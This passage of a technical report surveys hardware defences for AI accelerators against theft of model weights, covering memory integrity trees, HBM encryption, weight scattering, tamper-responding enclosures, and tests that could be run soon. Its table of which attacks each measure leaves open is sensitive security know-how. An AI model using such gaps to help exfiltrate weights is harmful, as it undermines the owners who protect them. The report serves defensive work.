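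| 64-byte lines, 64 short counters to a line | 3 billion | 2 | 3 GB | 0.7 MB |
| 4-kilobyte blocks, eight branches | 47 million | 2 | 0.4 GB | 6 MB |
| One version number for all the weights | 1 | 0 | None | A few bytes |

Six megabytes would fit on a chip like the H100, which has 50 megabytes of cache. Short counters save space but run out sooner, and the controller then has to re-encrypt all the lines that share them. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the controller must read a whole block to check any part of it. This is wasteful for scattered reads but suits model weights, which the accelerator reads in long runs.

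Reading memory in long runs also reduces the extra memory traffic in the simplest design, because eight neighbouring lines share each line of counters. Reading all the weights in order would add about 27% to the traffic. Text generation is usually limited by how fast the chip can read weights, so it would slow down by about a fifth. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the extra traffic would be about 0.4%.

The last row of the table works because, as Jain and colleagues note, weights don't change while a model is answering requests. If the accelerator generates a new key each time it loads a model, an attacker has no older version under that key to restore. The accelerator would still need a check value for each block, and a tree for data that changes, such as the intermediate data it stores for each conversation.

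Freshness is more urgent in the host's memory, because interposers have worked there. Protecting eight terabytes would need an integrity tree with 12 or 13 levels. A compromise with less overhead might be to protect only the page tables and other control data. With 2-megabyte pages, the table entries for eight terabytes take up about 32 megabytes, far less than the 256 megabytes that early SGX could protect. This should stop DDRop from planting false page-table entries on TDX, but the attacker could still make a virtual machine use old versions of its own data.

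### Measured costs

Published results suggest that strong memory protection is practical on small chips, but they don't show its overhead on a large accelerator. The University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department announced a talk by the researcher Kyungmi Lee on Sorbet, an AI chip with comprehensive memory protection. Lee describes the extra energy and area as "modest", and had the chip manufactured, which gives better evidence than a simulation. A research chip probably reads its memory far more slowly than an H100, so the result may not carry over.

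*YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, in which the memory chip does some of the arithmetic. The processor and the memory agree on a key, and each can decrypt data, work on them and encrypt the results, so someone watching the wires sees only ciphertext. The memory also decrypts only some of the bits of each number at a time, so someone who briefly sees its contents learns less. For small language models, the overhead compared with the same calculation on unencrypted data was 34% with 8-bit numbers and 9.3% with 32-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is more relevant to AI services, which favour short numbers to save memory. The system was designed for edge devices and would require a new kind of memory chip.

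ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a commercial programmable chip that always encrypts the memory inside its package and offers authenticated memory encryption with "rolling counters" to block replay attacks. AMD therefore sees a market for encryption within the package. But this chip family has switched from HBM to LPDDR5X, a slower memory used in laptops and phones, and the switch makes encryption easier.

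### Encrypting or scattering the weights in HBM

Published accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA's latest accelerators, the Blackwell generation, encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Blackwell B100 does but the earlier H100 does not. Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode on both generations only controls access to HBM and leaves the contents in plaintext. They are probably right, because their account is newer and more specific, and *Confidential LLM Inference* did not test a B100. A clear statement from NVIDIA would resolve the disagreement. For the next generation, VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin encrypts every bus across a rack of 72 accelerators, but this does not establish whether the data inside HBM are encrypted.

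Dedicated circuits could encrypt HBM at the speed an H100 reads it, although Jain and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive. A fast AES circuit can handle 16 bytes per clock cycle, so at 1.8 GHz about 100 of them could keep up with 3 terabytes a second. At roughly a million transistors each, they would take up little more than 0.1% of the H100. The overhead would be prohibitive if software did the work. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted link from the host to one accelerator, where a single processor core does the encryption, and an H100 reads its HBM 300 times as fast.

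This estimate leaves out energy, delay and the work of redesigning the chip. But GPUs can hide short delays by switching to other work while they wait for memory, and NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 already has encrypted memory with a bandwidth of well over a terabyte a second. "Prohibitive" therefore looks too strong for encryption alone, though it may be fair for encryption with a full tree of counters. Encryption alone would hide most weights and would let a tamper-detecting case erase one key instead of the whole memory.

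Owners of existing accelerators can't add encryption circuits, but they can scatter a model's weights in memory with software such as CloakLM, which also limits traffic on the PCIe link so that a thief can copy less through it. Jain and colleagues report near-native speed and describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Scattering can make theft harder, but it can't keep the weights secret. It would be least effective for a company that has adapted an open model, because a thief could compare each stolen page with the public version to work out where it belongs.

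The measures protect against different attacks, so an operator would need several of them:

| Measure | Would stop | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-responding case around the whole server | Fitting an interposer; probing the package | Tampering before sealing; software flaws; leaks through power cables |
| Protective die on the accelerator | Laser probing through the back of the processor | Taps on HBM or host memory; electromagnetic emissions |
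| Counters and a tree for host memory | BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop; also TEE.fail, if the counters feed into the encryption | Patterns in the addresses, as in Membuster |
| HBM encryption | Reading the HBM's wires, or its contents after chilling | Malicious firmware; stolen session keys; probing the processor |
| Scattering weights in HBM | Quick reconstruction from a raw copy | A thief who also copies the page tables |

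The tamper-protection case would stop the most attacks but is the furthest from being a product. The two kinds of memory protection need new chips, although chipmakers already know how to design the circuits.

### Tests that could start soon

The slowdown from fast memory encryption is the easiest thing to measure. A team could run a model on one RTX PRO 6000 with confidential mode on and then off, using short prompts and long answers to limit the effect of traffic with the host. The remaining slowdown would be an upper limit on how much memory encryption slows that card. NVIDIA would have difficulty arguing that HBM encryption is impractical if the slowdown were 1 or 2%, whereas 20% would support Jain and colleagues.

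Chipmakers could estimate the overhead of ensuring freshness before building anything by recording the memory traffic of real models and simulating the designs in the table of counters. Publishing the recordings would let outside researchers check the results and try other designs.

AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips will allow a well-controlled test when samples arrive in 2027, because each has a standard version with the same footprint. A chip laboratory could first read a secret from the standard version with a laser, then try the same attack on the protected one. If the attack failed only on the protected chip, that would be good evidence that a protective die works. The laboratory could then heat a similar pair of stacked dies to an accelerator's operating temperature and measure how much harder they are to cool.

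Enclosures need a longer trial. If 300 sealed, liquid-cooled accelerators ran for a year without a false alarm, their makers could be 95% confident that the annual false-alarm rate was below 1% per unit. An independent team should also receive twelve of the accelerators, with the design documents, and try to extract a known key. If the team extracted the key after ruining two or three, the enclosure would deter a bribed technician but not a state. If it ruined all twelve without extracting the key, a sealed accelerator would be a realistic option for customers who don't trust the data centre.
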